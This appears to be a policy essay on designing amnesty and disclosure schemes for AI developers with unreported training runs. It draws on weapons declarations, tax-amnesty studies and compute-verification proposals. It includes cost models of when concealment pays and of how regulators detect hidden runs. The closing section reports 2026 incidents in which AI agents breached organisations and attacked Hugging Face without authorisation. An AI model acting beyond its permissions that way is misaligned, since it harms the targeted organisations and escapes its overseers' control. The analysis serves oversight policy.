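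Libya's chemical declaration was less complete, because the government hid part of the programme. In 2004 it declared 24.7 tonnes of sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, and OPCW inspectors verified this stock. That September an American official told Congress that verification of Libya's disarmament was "essentially complete". After Muammar Qadhafi's government fell in 2011, its successor announced that it had found more chemical weapons. OPCW (2012) confirmed that these included undeclared mustard agent and chemical munitions, mainly artillery shells.

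### South Korea's late reports

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made only 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of about 10 per cent uranium-235, with some reaching 77 per cent. The government said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004.

South Korea submitted the report with its first declaration under an "additional protocol", an agreement to wider inspections that had taken effect in February. But inspectors had been asking questions for years. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that South Korea twice refused to let them visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It let them in during March 2004 but didn't allow them to take samples.

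South Korea admitted to a separate experiment only after inspectors had found evidence of it. In 1997 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found traces of plutonium in samples from a research reactor in Seoul. South Korea acknowledged nothing when the agency raised the matter in 1999. In March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first, it admitted that scientists had tried to separate plutonium in 1982.

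The August declaration was incomplete too. Inspections revealed some undeclared work to turn uranium compounds into metal, and South Korea described another enrichment experiment in October, after the agency had asked about published information. Inspectors couldn't confirm how much uranium metal the country had made, because it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

The agency's board called the failures a "serious concern" but welcomed the corrections and noted that the quantities were small and the experiments had apparently stopped (IAEA, 2004). It did not find South Korea non-compliant, and the Arms Control Association reports that the board didn't refer the case to the Security Council, despite widespread speculation that it would. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) objects that Iran was treated far more harshly for similar violations. It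 compares the 8 kilograms of uranium Iran used in its enrichment experiments with South Korea's 3.5. The article openly criticises the agency, and the weight of uranium is only one measure of a programme's seriousness. Still, AI developers would notice if a regulator gave friendly companies better terms.

### Syria's unfinished declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed.

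The OPCW could certify only the destruction of what Syria had declared. Al-Bab (2025) notes that people on social media took this to mean the country had no chemical weapons left. In 2016 the OPCW's head complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and the United States responded with air strikes. The human rights group SNHR reports that Syria had amended its declaration 20 times by October 2024.

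Inspectors gained much better access after Assad fell in December 2024, but only seven of the 26 disputed issues since 2014 had been settled (OPCW, 2025). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the old government had declared 26 sites, while information reaching the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others.

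Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) describes a large undeclared cache that inspectors found in May 2026, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack. A Syrian official said the cache contained more than 70 rockets and bombs. In June the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions to Syria's declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In July Syria regained the voting rights it had lost in 2021. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, which Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* says were unfilled.

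The search was still producing results in early November, when a team identified probable chemical-weapons equipment, according to an announcement by the OPCW's head reported in SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible. Air strikes have damaged sites, and the old government hid or destroyed records. New managers who inherit a secret training run could face the same problem if their predecessors deleted the logs, and a regulator would need a way to accept an honest but incomplete account.

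### Did the owners still want what they were hiding?

South Africa described its weapons after giving them up, and South Korea reported experiments that had apparently ended. Libya's nuclear programme had cost a great deal without producing any enriched uranium. Syria was fighting a civil war and kept using chemical weapons. Its declaration was prompted by the most severe threat of the four but was by far the least reliable, so pressure can evidently produce a declaration without making it complete.

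Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Libya's hidden mustard agent doesn't fit the pattern well. New governments also helped expose the hidden chemical weapons in Libya and Syria, so the lack of similar discoveries elsewhere doesn't prove that other declarations were complete. But the pattern resembles that of the cartels, most of which had collapsed before anyone confessed.

### Checking a first declaration

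The uranium balance has a rough equivalent for AI. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 H100-equivalents, each delivering an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. In 300 days, the chips can perform about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer declares training runs that total 6 × 10^25 FLOP, it has 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP left to explain, more than four times the European threshold.

A gap in the balance may have an innocent explanation. The comparison with weapons is weakest here, because weapon-grade uranium has few uses, whereas AI chips have many lawful ones besides training. A gap would therefore give an AI regulator a reason to ask for logs, but it would not be evidence of a hidden training run. The method also fails if the developer rented computing power that the regulator doesn't know about.

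The regulator would therefore need other evidence, as the inspectors did. Samples exposed South Korea's plutonium experiment, and suppliers contradicted Libya's dates. For AI, the equivalents would be cloud providers' bills, chip sellers' invoices and interviews with engineers. The regulator should also require developers to preserve their logs from the day it announces a scheme, because South Africa and South Korea had both lost or destroyed records that inspectors later wanted.

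Even a thorough check of declared models would not show how many models exist. In 2014 inspectors could account for all the chemicals Syria had declared and removed, but nobody could tell what share of its arsenal they made up. If a regulator announced that it had secured "all declared models", people could likewise mistake this for all models.

### What should a correction cost?

Some first declarations will probably be wrong. If the regulator treats each correction as a new violation, developers have a reason to stand by a false account. But if it never penalizes corrections, a developer can admit only what the regulator has already found, as Syria often seemed to do.

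Suppose the invented developer had two undeclared runs, each with a €60 million fine and €20 million of overdue work. It declared only the first, and the regulator waived the fine for that run. It is now considering declaring the second.

| Treatment of the second run | Cost of correcting | Cost if caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction is free; a developer that is caught pays the second fine | €20 million | €80 million | 25% |
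| Correction cancels the first waiver; a developer that is caught pays both fines | €80 million | €140 million | 57% |
| Correction is free; a developer that is caught pays both fines | €20 million | €140 million | 14% |

The last rule works best because it punishes only developers that wait to be caught, but it must clearly define being caught. South Korea's plutonium admission came after inspectors had asked about their samples, so it wouldn't qualify as a correction without penalty. A developer that found an old miscount in its own files would qualify. The rule should cancel the first waiver only for deliberate omissions, because otherwise honest developers with poor records would be afraid to declare anything.

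### Paying for what people hand over

Qadhafi complained in November 2004 that Libya had received too little compensation and no security guarantees, and that other countries would not follow its example. Several governments have also paid private owners for weapons. Australia bought back roughly 650,000 newly banned guns in 1996–97, New Zealand bought more than 50,000 in 2019, and Canada has since begun paying for rifles it banned.

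Neither Australia nor New Zealand had a complete register of the guns it was banning, so, as with the Syrian declaration, these totals don't show exactly what share was collected. Researchers also disagree about how much the Australian buyback reduced gun deaths, which were already falling. Payment removes a financial reason for keeping a banned gun, but someone who wants the gun for a crime still has a reason to keep it.

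Another weakness of buying in AI chips is that the developer could use the money to rent replacements. At an assumed $25,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost the state $250 million, enough to rent the same number for about 17 months at $2 per chip-hour. Payment makes more sense for work that protects the public, such as securing a model, than for hardware the developer can easily replace.

### Surrendering something that can be copied

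Libya handed over its centrifuges, but taking its documents did nothing about any copies held by the smuggling network's other customers. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on nuclear weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread.

A trained model is a set of files, so it is much more like the design than the centrifuge. Inspectors can count bombs as workers destroy them, but they can't watch a developer destroy copies they don't know exist.

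The South African inspectors regarded a component as destroyed only if, among other things, nobody could reconstruct it faster or more cheaply than designing or building it again. By that test, deleting a finished AI model isn't enough if the developer keeps a version saved late in training, because the developer could finish training that version in days. The inspectors also recommended keeping the programme's archives for three months in case of further questions, and then destroying them. An AI regulator that ordered a deletion would likewise need to examine the model and its logs first, and keep them secure meanwhile.

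## Does an amnesty encourage later concealment?

An amnesty also affects people who haven't broken the rule yet. A taxpayer who expects lenient treatment later has less to fear from evading tax now, and a developer deciding whether to report its next training run could reason the same way. A small rise in concealment might be acceptable in exchange for the disclosures a scheme brings in, so the size of the effect matters as well as its direction.

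### Evading with a way back

*Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2014) models a government that first sets the fine for people who disclose. Taxpayers then decide whether to hide income abroad, before they know how likely the tax office is to find it. Later they learn whether the chance is low, as usual, or high, perhaps because an informant has sold a bank's records, and they can disclose or risk an audit. The model also treats guilt about evasion as a monetary cost, which is higher for some people than others and ends when they disclose.

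Suppose 100 taxpayers each owe €100, and an evader who is caught pays €300 in all. The chance of detection is usually 10 per cent, but there is a one in four chance that it will rise to 30 per cent. The average is 15 per cent, so an evader expects to pay €45 instead of €100. Without a disclosure programme, everyone who would pay less than €55 for a clear conscience evades.

Now suppose evaders can escape the fine by disclosing and paying the €100. Without this option, a person with a conscience cost of €60 would pay honestly. With it, if they evade and the chance of detection stays low, their expected cost is €90 (€30 in payments and €60 in conscience). If the chance of detection rises, they disclose and pay €100, the same as an honest taxpayer. The possible rise therefore no longer deters them from evading, nor does it deter anyone else with a conscience cost below €70.

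A government can weaken this incentive by charging disclosers more than the tax they owe. The table assumes that conscience costs are spread evenly from zero to €100 and that the tax office spends €200 on each evader it catches.

| Terms for disclosers | Taxpayers who evade at first | Revenue after the cost of pursuing evaders |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 55 | €5,325 |
| Tax plus 30% | 60 | €5,400 |
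| Tax only | 70 | €5,100 |

Langenmayr proves in general that even a programme with the best possible fine (30 per cent here) leads more people to evade tax, but still leaves the state better off if disclosures save the tax office work. Without that saving, the best fine is so high that nobody discloses.

The saving seems to be real, judging by Langenmayr's survey of German tax offices, although about 16 per cent of respondents said a disclosure increased their work because they had to check the facts. Langenmayr estimates that the extra disclosures after a German state bought Swiss bank data in 2010 raised about €468 million in a year, or €26,000 per disclosure. But that estimate compares periods of high and low risk of detection under the same programme, so it doesn't show what Germany would have collected without the programme.

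The economic model includes only monetary gains and losses, so its conclusion is too favourable to amnesties when applied to AI, where late disclosure can't undo the time an AI model was unsecured.

### American money in tax havens

To test the prediction, Langenmayr examined how Americans' deposits in a group of offshore centres, including the Cayman Islands and Singapore, changed after the IRS opened its 2009 programme. She used the synthetic-control method, which compares a country with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match its figures before the change. Canada made up 77 per cent of this "synthetic United States", and Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden made up the rest.

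The two sets of deposits moved closely together from 2006 until the programme began. American deposits then rose relative to the comparison deposits, which Langenmayr interprets as a sign of more evasion. She shows the gap in a graph but doesn't give a figure for it. Both sets fell in absolute terms, but American deposits fell less. The programme may therefore have slowed a withdrawal of money from tax havens that was already under way.

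A second comparison, based mostly on Denmark, gave a similar result. Langenmayr also repeated the analysis as if each of the other countries had opened a programme, and found that the American gap was unusually large. But there were only 14 possible comparison countries, so even if the American gap was the largest, that would happen by chance at least one time in 15.

The deposits are also an imperfect measure of evasion. They include companies' money and accounts on which the owners pay tax. The offshore centres counted exclude Switzerland, where 42 per cent of the accounts disclosed in 2009 were held, so an American who moved money from UBS to Singapore to escape the investigation would have raised the measured deposits without evading any more tax. The result fits the model, but it is weak evidence for a large effect.

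### Amnesties that come round again

Repeated amnesties should be a stronger test, because each one gives people more reason to expect another. *Tax Amnesty and Political Participation* (Torgler and Schaltegger, 2004) counts more than 60 in American states since late 1982. *An Examination of Firms' Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (Shevlin, Thornock and Williams, 2017) compared firms based in states that held amnesties with firms based elsewhere. It found that firms became more aggressive in reducing their state income tax after their state's first amnesty, and still more aggressive after each later one. The effect was stronger among small firms. Texas McCombs' *Trump's New Tax Plan Seeks to Avoid Hidden Costs of Amnesty* puts the cost to the states at $38 billion over 32 years.

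Aggressive tax planning can be legal, so these figures don't measure evasion. States also choose when to hold amnesties. Ross and Buckwalter's *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties* describes how amnesties became popular with states that were short of cash in the Great Recession. Many firms were short of cash then too, so they had reasons to cut their tax bills apart from any amnesty.

Other American studies are more reassuring. Alm and Beck (1993), in *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, found that Colorado's 1985 amnesty had virtually no lasting effect on the level or trend of tax collections. But Colorado also stepped up enforcement afterwards, which may have hidden some harm. A study of deliberate misreporting in company accounts, described in the business magazine CFO, found that the odds of a firm beginning to misreport were 38.9 per cent lower in the year after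 its state held an amnesty and 36 per cent lower in the second year. The researchers suspect that the odds fell because enforcement increases after an amnesty.

Italy's repeated amnesties show why people might expect another. Its tax shield of 2001–02 brought back about €56 billion for a charge of 2.5 per cent. By 2004, according to Torgler and Schaltegger, the government was already discussing a "super-scudo" that would include firms, and in 2009 it offered the shield described earlier. Anyone who hid money in 2003 expecting a new amnesty did get one, but these events don't show how much money Italians hid for that reason.

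*Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms* (Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael, 2018) uses a simulation to illustrate how such expectations could work. It trains a neural network to find the best strategy for an invented firm under Greek tax rules. The firm faces a 24 per cent tax and a 5 per cent chance of an audit each year. When the government offers an amnesty, the firm can pay a fee of 2.3 per cent for each past year it wants to protect from audit.

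| Amnesty | Average share of profit hidden |
|---|---|
| Never | 29% |
| 20% chance each year | 40% |
| Every five years | 43% |
| Always available | 100% |

With an amnesty every five years, the firm hides more as the next one approaches if it was audited recently. None of this is evidence about real firms. The researchers set the firm's level of caution to make it hide 40 per cent in the second case, which matches an estimate for Greece.

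### The people who had paid all along

An amnesty can also affect people who were never tempted to wait for one. Torgler and Schaltegger describe how honest taxpayers may feel cheated when evaders get special terms. These taxpayers may also conclude that evasion is more common and less serious than they had thought, and so see less reason to pay in full.

Laboratory experiments can separate these reactions from changes in enforcement. *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) reports that participants' average compliance fell after an amnesty. The fall came from those who had complied moderately, while those who had complied most continued to do so. Compliance was higher after an amnesty combined with tougher enforcement than after tougher enforcement alone.

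Torgler and Schaltegger ran experiments with 122 people in Switzerland and Costa Rica, who could vote on whether to hold an amnesty. The voters generally rejected it. Compliance rose after the vote, but only when participants had been able to discuss the question first. This suggests that people care how a government decides on an amnesty as well as what the amnesty offers. But the participants were playing for $20 at most, and companies with legal departments may not react the same way.

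For AI developers that reported on time, resentment probably matters less than competition. If a developer lost customers to a rival with a hidden training run, and the rival then received a full waiver, the developer would have a commercial reason to hide its own next run, regardless of whether its managers thought the waiver was fair.

### Can the design prevent it?

Defenders of disclosure schemes can argue that a standing programme with modest relief is safer than a generous surprise amnesty. The worked example supports the case for modest relief, because the 30 per cent surcharge leads to five new evaders and the full waiver to 15. But making a programme permanent does not by itself prevent concealment. In the Greek simulation, the firm hides everything when a cheap amnesty is always available.

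Theorists disagree about whether a standing programme can pay for itself when people expect it. Schmittdiel (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure Programs for Tax Evaders*, finds that it can, because some evaders come to feel guiltier after they file. Schmittdiel contrasts this with Malik and Schwab's model, in which a guaranteed amnesty is never the government's best choice if taxpayers are risk-neutral. Later guilt is also a weak basis for a scheme aimed at companies. None of the field studies compares a standing programme with a surprise one.

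Another defence is that an amnesty tied to a new law forgives only conduct from a period that can't recur. In the European Union, one such period is the year to August 2026, when the law's duties already applied to new models but the AI Office couldn't yet impose fines. An amnesty limited to that year would give developers no direct reason to hide a training run in 2027.

People may still expect another window. Participants in Alm, McKee and Beck's experiment became more likely to expect a second amnesty after the first, even though they had been told there would be none. The IRS did not announce a successor to its 2009 programme, but two more followed. AI laws will probably change often, and a government could use each new threshold as a reason for another window. The defence therefore holds only if the legislature resists using new thresholds this way.

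Tougher enforcement after the amnesty has the best experimental support, and the Colorado and misreporting studies are consistent with it. But CFO notes that audits often increase after state amnesties, and Shevlin and colleagues still found more aggressive tax planning. So tougher enforcement doesn't reliably cancel the effect, and these studies provide little evidence about higher fines without more detection. If the invented developer's fine doubled to €120 million but its chance of discovery stayed at 10 per cent, staying silent would have an expected cost of €14 million, still less than the €20 million of work it avoided.

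### Training first and disclosing later

An AI developer is well placed to follow the strategy Langenmayr describes, concealing its work at first and disclosing it if the risk of discovery rises. A training run takes only months, and the developer can start selling the model soon afterwards. By the time a leak makes discovery likely, the developer may already have gained most of the benefit of skipping the required work.

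Suppose the hypothetical developer is about to start a run, with the same €20 million of work, €15 million head start and €60 million fine as before. It estimates a 20 per cent chance of discovery, and a 40 per cent chance that leaked chip-sales records will later raise this to 90 per cent. If a scheme exists, the developer discloses only if the records leak.

| Terms | Expected net cost of hiding the run |
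|---|---|
| No scheme | €23.4 million |
| Full waiver of the fine | €2.6 million |
| Full waiver, but the developer surrenders its head start if it discloses or is caught | €10.4 million |
| Fine reduced by a quarter | €20.6 million |
| Full waiver, but only for runs before a cut-off date that has passed | €23.4 million |

Without a scheme, the developer complies because hiding the run costs more than €20 million. With a full waiver, it would hide the run, even if the scheme also took away its head start. With a quarter off the fine, complying is still slightly cheaper than hiding. The developer would also still disclose after a leak, because disclosing would cost €65 million and it would expect to lose €72 million by staying silent. If the scheme has a past cut-off date, the developer can't hide a new run and use the amnesty later.

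The cut-off for eligible training runs should fall before the first public mention of the scheme. If a regulator announced a 90-day window that covered every run begun before the window closed, a developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents could train a model past the European threshold during those 90 days and still qualify. For the European Union, 2 August 2026 would be a natural cut-off, since the year without fines ended then.

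The cut-off date should apply to the computation as well as to the start of the run. Otherwise a developer could begin a small run before the cut-off and do most of the training afterwards, or keep extending an old model. For a run in progress on that date, the regulator could require a report within two weeks of the announcement and give no relief for training that continued unreported after that. Developers could backdate their logs, so officials would need to compare them with cloud bills and chip deliveries.

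Other conditions would close the remaining gaps:

- a developer and its affiliates can use the full waiver only once, like the Swiss tax amnesty
- the waiver doesn't cover a model that the developer first released after the cut-off without reporting it
- for later runs, a full waiver is available only for an honest mistake that the developer reports within weeks of discovering it.

A developer that planned to train first and disclose later could meet the last condition only by lying about when it learned of the duty, and its lawyers' records could expose the lie.

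These limits can also discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer has one hidden run from before the cut-off and another from after it. If it discloses the first, officials will probably ask about the second, so it may disclose neither. A small reduction in the fine for later runs, such as the one-quarter reduction in the table, would give it a reason to declare both together.

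## Which hidden AI developers would a scheme reach?

A cut-off date in the past stops developers from planning to use an amnesty, but it doesn't itself give a developer with an old undeclared training run a reason to come forward. That developer's decision still depends on whether it expects to lose more by staying silent than by reporting. A regulator can look up the fine and estimate the overdue compliance work, but the chance of discovery is much harder to estimate. It differs widely between a firm that has never heard of the duty to report and a government that is deliberately hiding a project.

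### What sets the chance of discovery?

To penalise an undeclared run, a regulator has to learn that a developer had enough chips, establish that the developer trained a large model on them, and prove that the training passed the threshold. If the regulator's chances at these steps are 80, 50 and 75 per cent, its overall chance of success is 30 per cent. If its chance at the second step is only 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 6 per cent, and even a perfect list of chip owners would raise that only to 7.5 per cent.

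*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the search into two tasks. Inspectors can check whether the owners of known data centres have accounted for everything their chips did, and they can look for data centres that nobody has declared. For the second task, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on spotting secret buildings, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow.

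If a model is on sale, officials can also test it to roughly estimate its training compute, because performance improves fairly predictably with compute. They don't need any confidential information to do this. Erben and colleagues suggest using such estimates to spot-check models that providers say are well below the threshold, and to find undeclared runs. An estimate is only a reason for suspicion, because algorithms keep improving and a newer model may need less compute to reach the same performance.

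Once officials have a provider's name and figures, they can compare several estimates of the same run, including one based on electricity. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so at an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4.9 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A provider that reported this much energy for a run of 10^24 FLOP would have to explain a tenfold gap. But the provider supplies all these figures, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them can't detect fraudulent reporting. To detect fraud, officials or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

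Cloud companies are a more independent source. They already keep billing records, which could show a regulator which customers used thousands of linked chips for months. Erben and colleagues also discuss making cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering, and making chip sellers report large sales. These records put an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. They are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. The legal obstacle is larger. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help to get their records. These proposals are the researchers' own and don't represent the European Commission's position.

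More conclusive methods aren't ready. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, and devices attached to them, that could record what the chips did. They expect that determined violators could defeat these until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, although inspectors who can enter a data centre can often do without the missing technology. Both studies focus on hostile governments. A regulator dealing with a company in its own territory has an easier task because it can demand documents and entry.

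### Which clusters could a government find?

The most detailed ratings of search methods come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to build superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. An appendix rates eleven methods a government could use to find such clusters within its borders. In the table, "very" means very useful and "some" means somewhat useful but unreliable. The top row, which isn't in the treaty, shows how long each cluster would take to reach the European threshold at the draft's assumed speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip.

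| | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 days | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 20 years |
| Mandatory reporting | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Very | Some | Some |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Some |
| Intelligence and interviews | Very | Very | Very | Very | Some |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Some | – | – |
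| Electricity monitoring | Some | Some | – | – | – |
| Whistleblower programmes | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Black-market monitoring | – | – | Some | Very | Very |
| Storage and compensation | – | – | Some | Very | Very |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | Very | Very |
| Tracking through chip software | – | – | – | Some | Some |

The ratings are judgements, and they assume that the United States and China lead the effort and that governments have powers the EU's AI Office lacks.

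Even so, the pattern is encouraging for a regulator enforcing today's laws. A cluster of 100 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so only the clusters in the three left-hand columns matter much, and Scher and colleagues think a government could find those most easily. Under their plan, authorities would monitor every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day and every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth.

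But a government that finds a cluster must still work out whether it was used for a training run, since the owner may have spent the whole year serving customers. The ratings don't cover that step, which is probably the hardest for a regulator. Chips that have left official channels are also difficult for outsiders to count. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

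A second set of ratings covers checks by one country on another. Whistleblower programmes are rated higher here, as very useful at every size, because foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about a secret site. Sting operations are left out because running them across borders would infringe other countries' sovereignty.

Storage and compensation means paying owners to move their chips into monitored sites. A government could buy the chips, or it could let owners keep them and use them for permitted work, with cheap electricity as an incentive. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them. Letting owners keep their chips would cost far less. A subsidy of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for 10,000 H100s running all year comes to about $3 million, compared with the $250 million estimated earlier for buying that many.

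But the payment would do little to uncover undeclared runs. Scher and colleagues rate it very useful only for clusters of 100 chips or fewer, which are too small to matter under present laws. It also covers only future use of the chips, so an owner could accept the payment without disclosing a model it trained last year.

### The four kinds of non-reporter

The table applies the reporting condition to each kind of developer. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the entries are rough estimates.

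| Developer | Chance of discovery, as it sees it | Gain from secrecy | Relief most likely to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the duty | None, until someone mentions the duty | None intended | A letter, a full waiver and time to do the work |
| Miscounted or disputes the count | High for the model, lower for the violation | Moderate | A ruling that requires no admission |
| Chose silence | Low to moderate | High | A full waiver, once new evidence raises the risk |
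| State-backed | Very low for any penalty that would hurt | Very high | Concessions from other governments |

An unaware developer is often easy to find, because it has made no effort to hide, may rent its chips from a well-known company, and probably advertises its model. If the regulator sends it a letter, the developer learns that the duty exists and that the regulator knows its name, so its estimate of the chance of being caught rises from zero to a substantial level. A small firm may still not come forward, because its maximum fine is low compared with the cost of the overdue work. It may also need extra time or help with the evaluations. The problem is smaller in New York, where the duty to register applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and officials could probably list most of the candidates from public information.

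A developer that disputes the count usually has a model on the market, so it is unsure whether the regulator could prove a violation. As in the earlier example about synthetic data, it is more likely to come forward for a ruling that requires no admission than for a waiver alone. European law already offers part of this. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, providers can notify and contest the systemic-risk classification at the same time. But that procedure suits a provider that accepts it is over the threshold and thinks its model is harmless, while a provider that thinks it is under the threshold needs a ruling on the count. Once such rulings were available, a developer that had never asked for one would find it harder to claim an honest misunderstanding, so the offer should also reach some developers that chose their counting method for convenience.

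A developer that chose not to report thinks the risk of being caught is low. In Europe the risk is higher than it may seem, because the duties apply only to models on the European market. A developer that breaks them has generally put its model on sale there or plans to, and officials can test what it sells. Still, a waiver alone is unlikely to persuade the developer to come forward. Something has to make it think detection is more likely first, such as a leak of sales records or an employee who is willing to talk.

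The longer a developer stays silent, the more likely it is to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent a year, the cumulative chance is 23 per cent over five years and 40 per cent over ten. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years. A developer that officials never investigate would presumably still be safe from fines after five years, so the rule would lengthen the risk mainly for developers that the AI Office already suspects.

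For a covert state project, the reporting condition hardly applies. Foreign intelligence agencies may well know about a site with 100,000 chips, but no civil regulator can fine it enough to change a government's mind. The owners of hidden weapons declared them in exchange for relief from sanctions or attack, and sometimes for nothing. A regulator can't offer such terms, but other governments can offer reciprocity. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path to their treaty that begins with the United States and China exchanging confidential yearly statements about their most consequential AI systems, the hardware behind them and the location of their data centres. Each would also notify the other before major training runs. Each country would receive information about its rival instead of forgiveness.

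### The EU's year without fines

There is little evidence from AI itself, but the EU's year of duties without fines, from August 2025 to August 2026, is close to an experiment. Under the reporting condition, a developer interested only in its own costs never reports when the fine is zero, because reporting makes it certain that the developer will have to do the overdue work.

Many developers cooperated anyway. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page reports that the AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical compliance dialogues with them. Most of the relevant providers signed the EU's code of practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls that year's approach "very cooperative".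 This behaviour doesn't show that fines are unnecessary, because these companies knew that fines were coming and had reputations and European customers to protect. The Commission's page also doesn't give the number of notifications received.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests, about safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or joined the informal dialogues.

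Those 30 companies are the closest thing to a list of AI non-reporters. The regulator had offered them a year of talks without fines, but they hadn't taken part. It isn't clear whether they were unaware of the offer, thought they were exempt or preferred to wait. Some may not have owed a summary yet, because developers had extra time for older models. The duty to publish a summary also covers general-purpose models far below 10^25 FLOP, so it's possible that few of the 30 had an undeclared training run above that threshold.

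The AI Office could identify these companies because anyone who looks for a summary can see that it is missing. The public can't see when a notification is missing. The episode is therefore good evidence that officials can use letters to follow up on visible failures, but almost no evidence about whether they can find hidden ones.

According to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the Commission said that several providers had complied with the requests by October, but did not name them. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions a fine.

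The Commission has also taken steps that could raise the chance of discovery. Mätzler reports in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) that it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and is building secure environments to test advanced models itself rather than rely only on providers' word. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. These measures will help most with models the Commission already knows about, and even there access can be slow. La Gazette France reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare, and the EU should build the capacity to check claims about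 compute.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, leading developers admitted that their models had taken unauthorised actions, mostly during tests. These were safety incidents, not unreported training runs, but they show how large AI companies behave when they have something embarrassing to report.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, made the first disclosure on 16 July, when it revealed that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents joined the attack during a test.

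Anthropic was next to disclose, on 30 July, that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. By 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was also citing incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026) reports her speech but gives no dates for those two companies' disclosures, so their place in the order is uncertain.

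Anthropic's announcement two weeks after the Hugging Face news resembles the cartel cases in which a raid on one market prompted confessions in another. The timing doesn't prove that the news prompted the announcement, since Anthropic may have needed those weeks to search its records. Either way, the company reported events that had gone unmentioned for up to three months after outsiders had learned what to look for.

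Virkkunen told journalists in November that OpenAI and Anthropic do report incidents to the AI Office, but that Brussels lacks an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't disclose a problem it hasn't noticed, however generous the terms. This limitation should matter less for training runs, because a developer knows what it spent on chips.

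A hidden training run is also less likely to be discovered than an attack. An attack has a victim who notices and complains, so a company that causes one has to expect discovery, whereas nobody outside the company suffers when it trains a model. Four large, closely watched companies were willing to admit to incidents, but that is weak evidence that an obscure company would admit to a hidden run.

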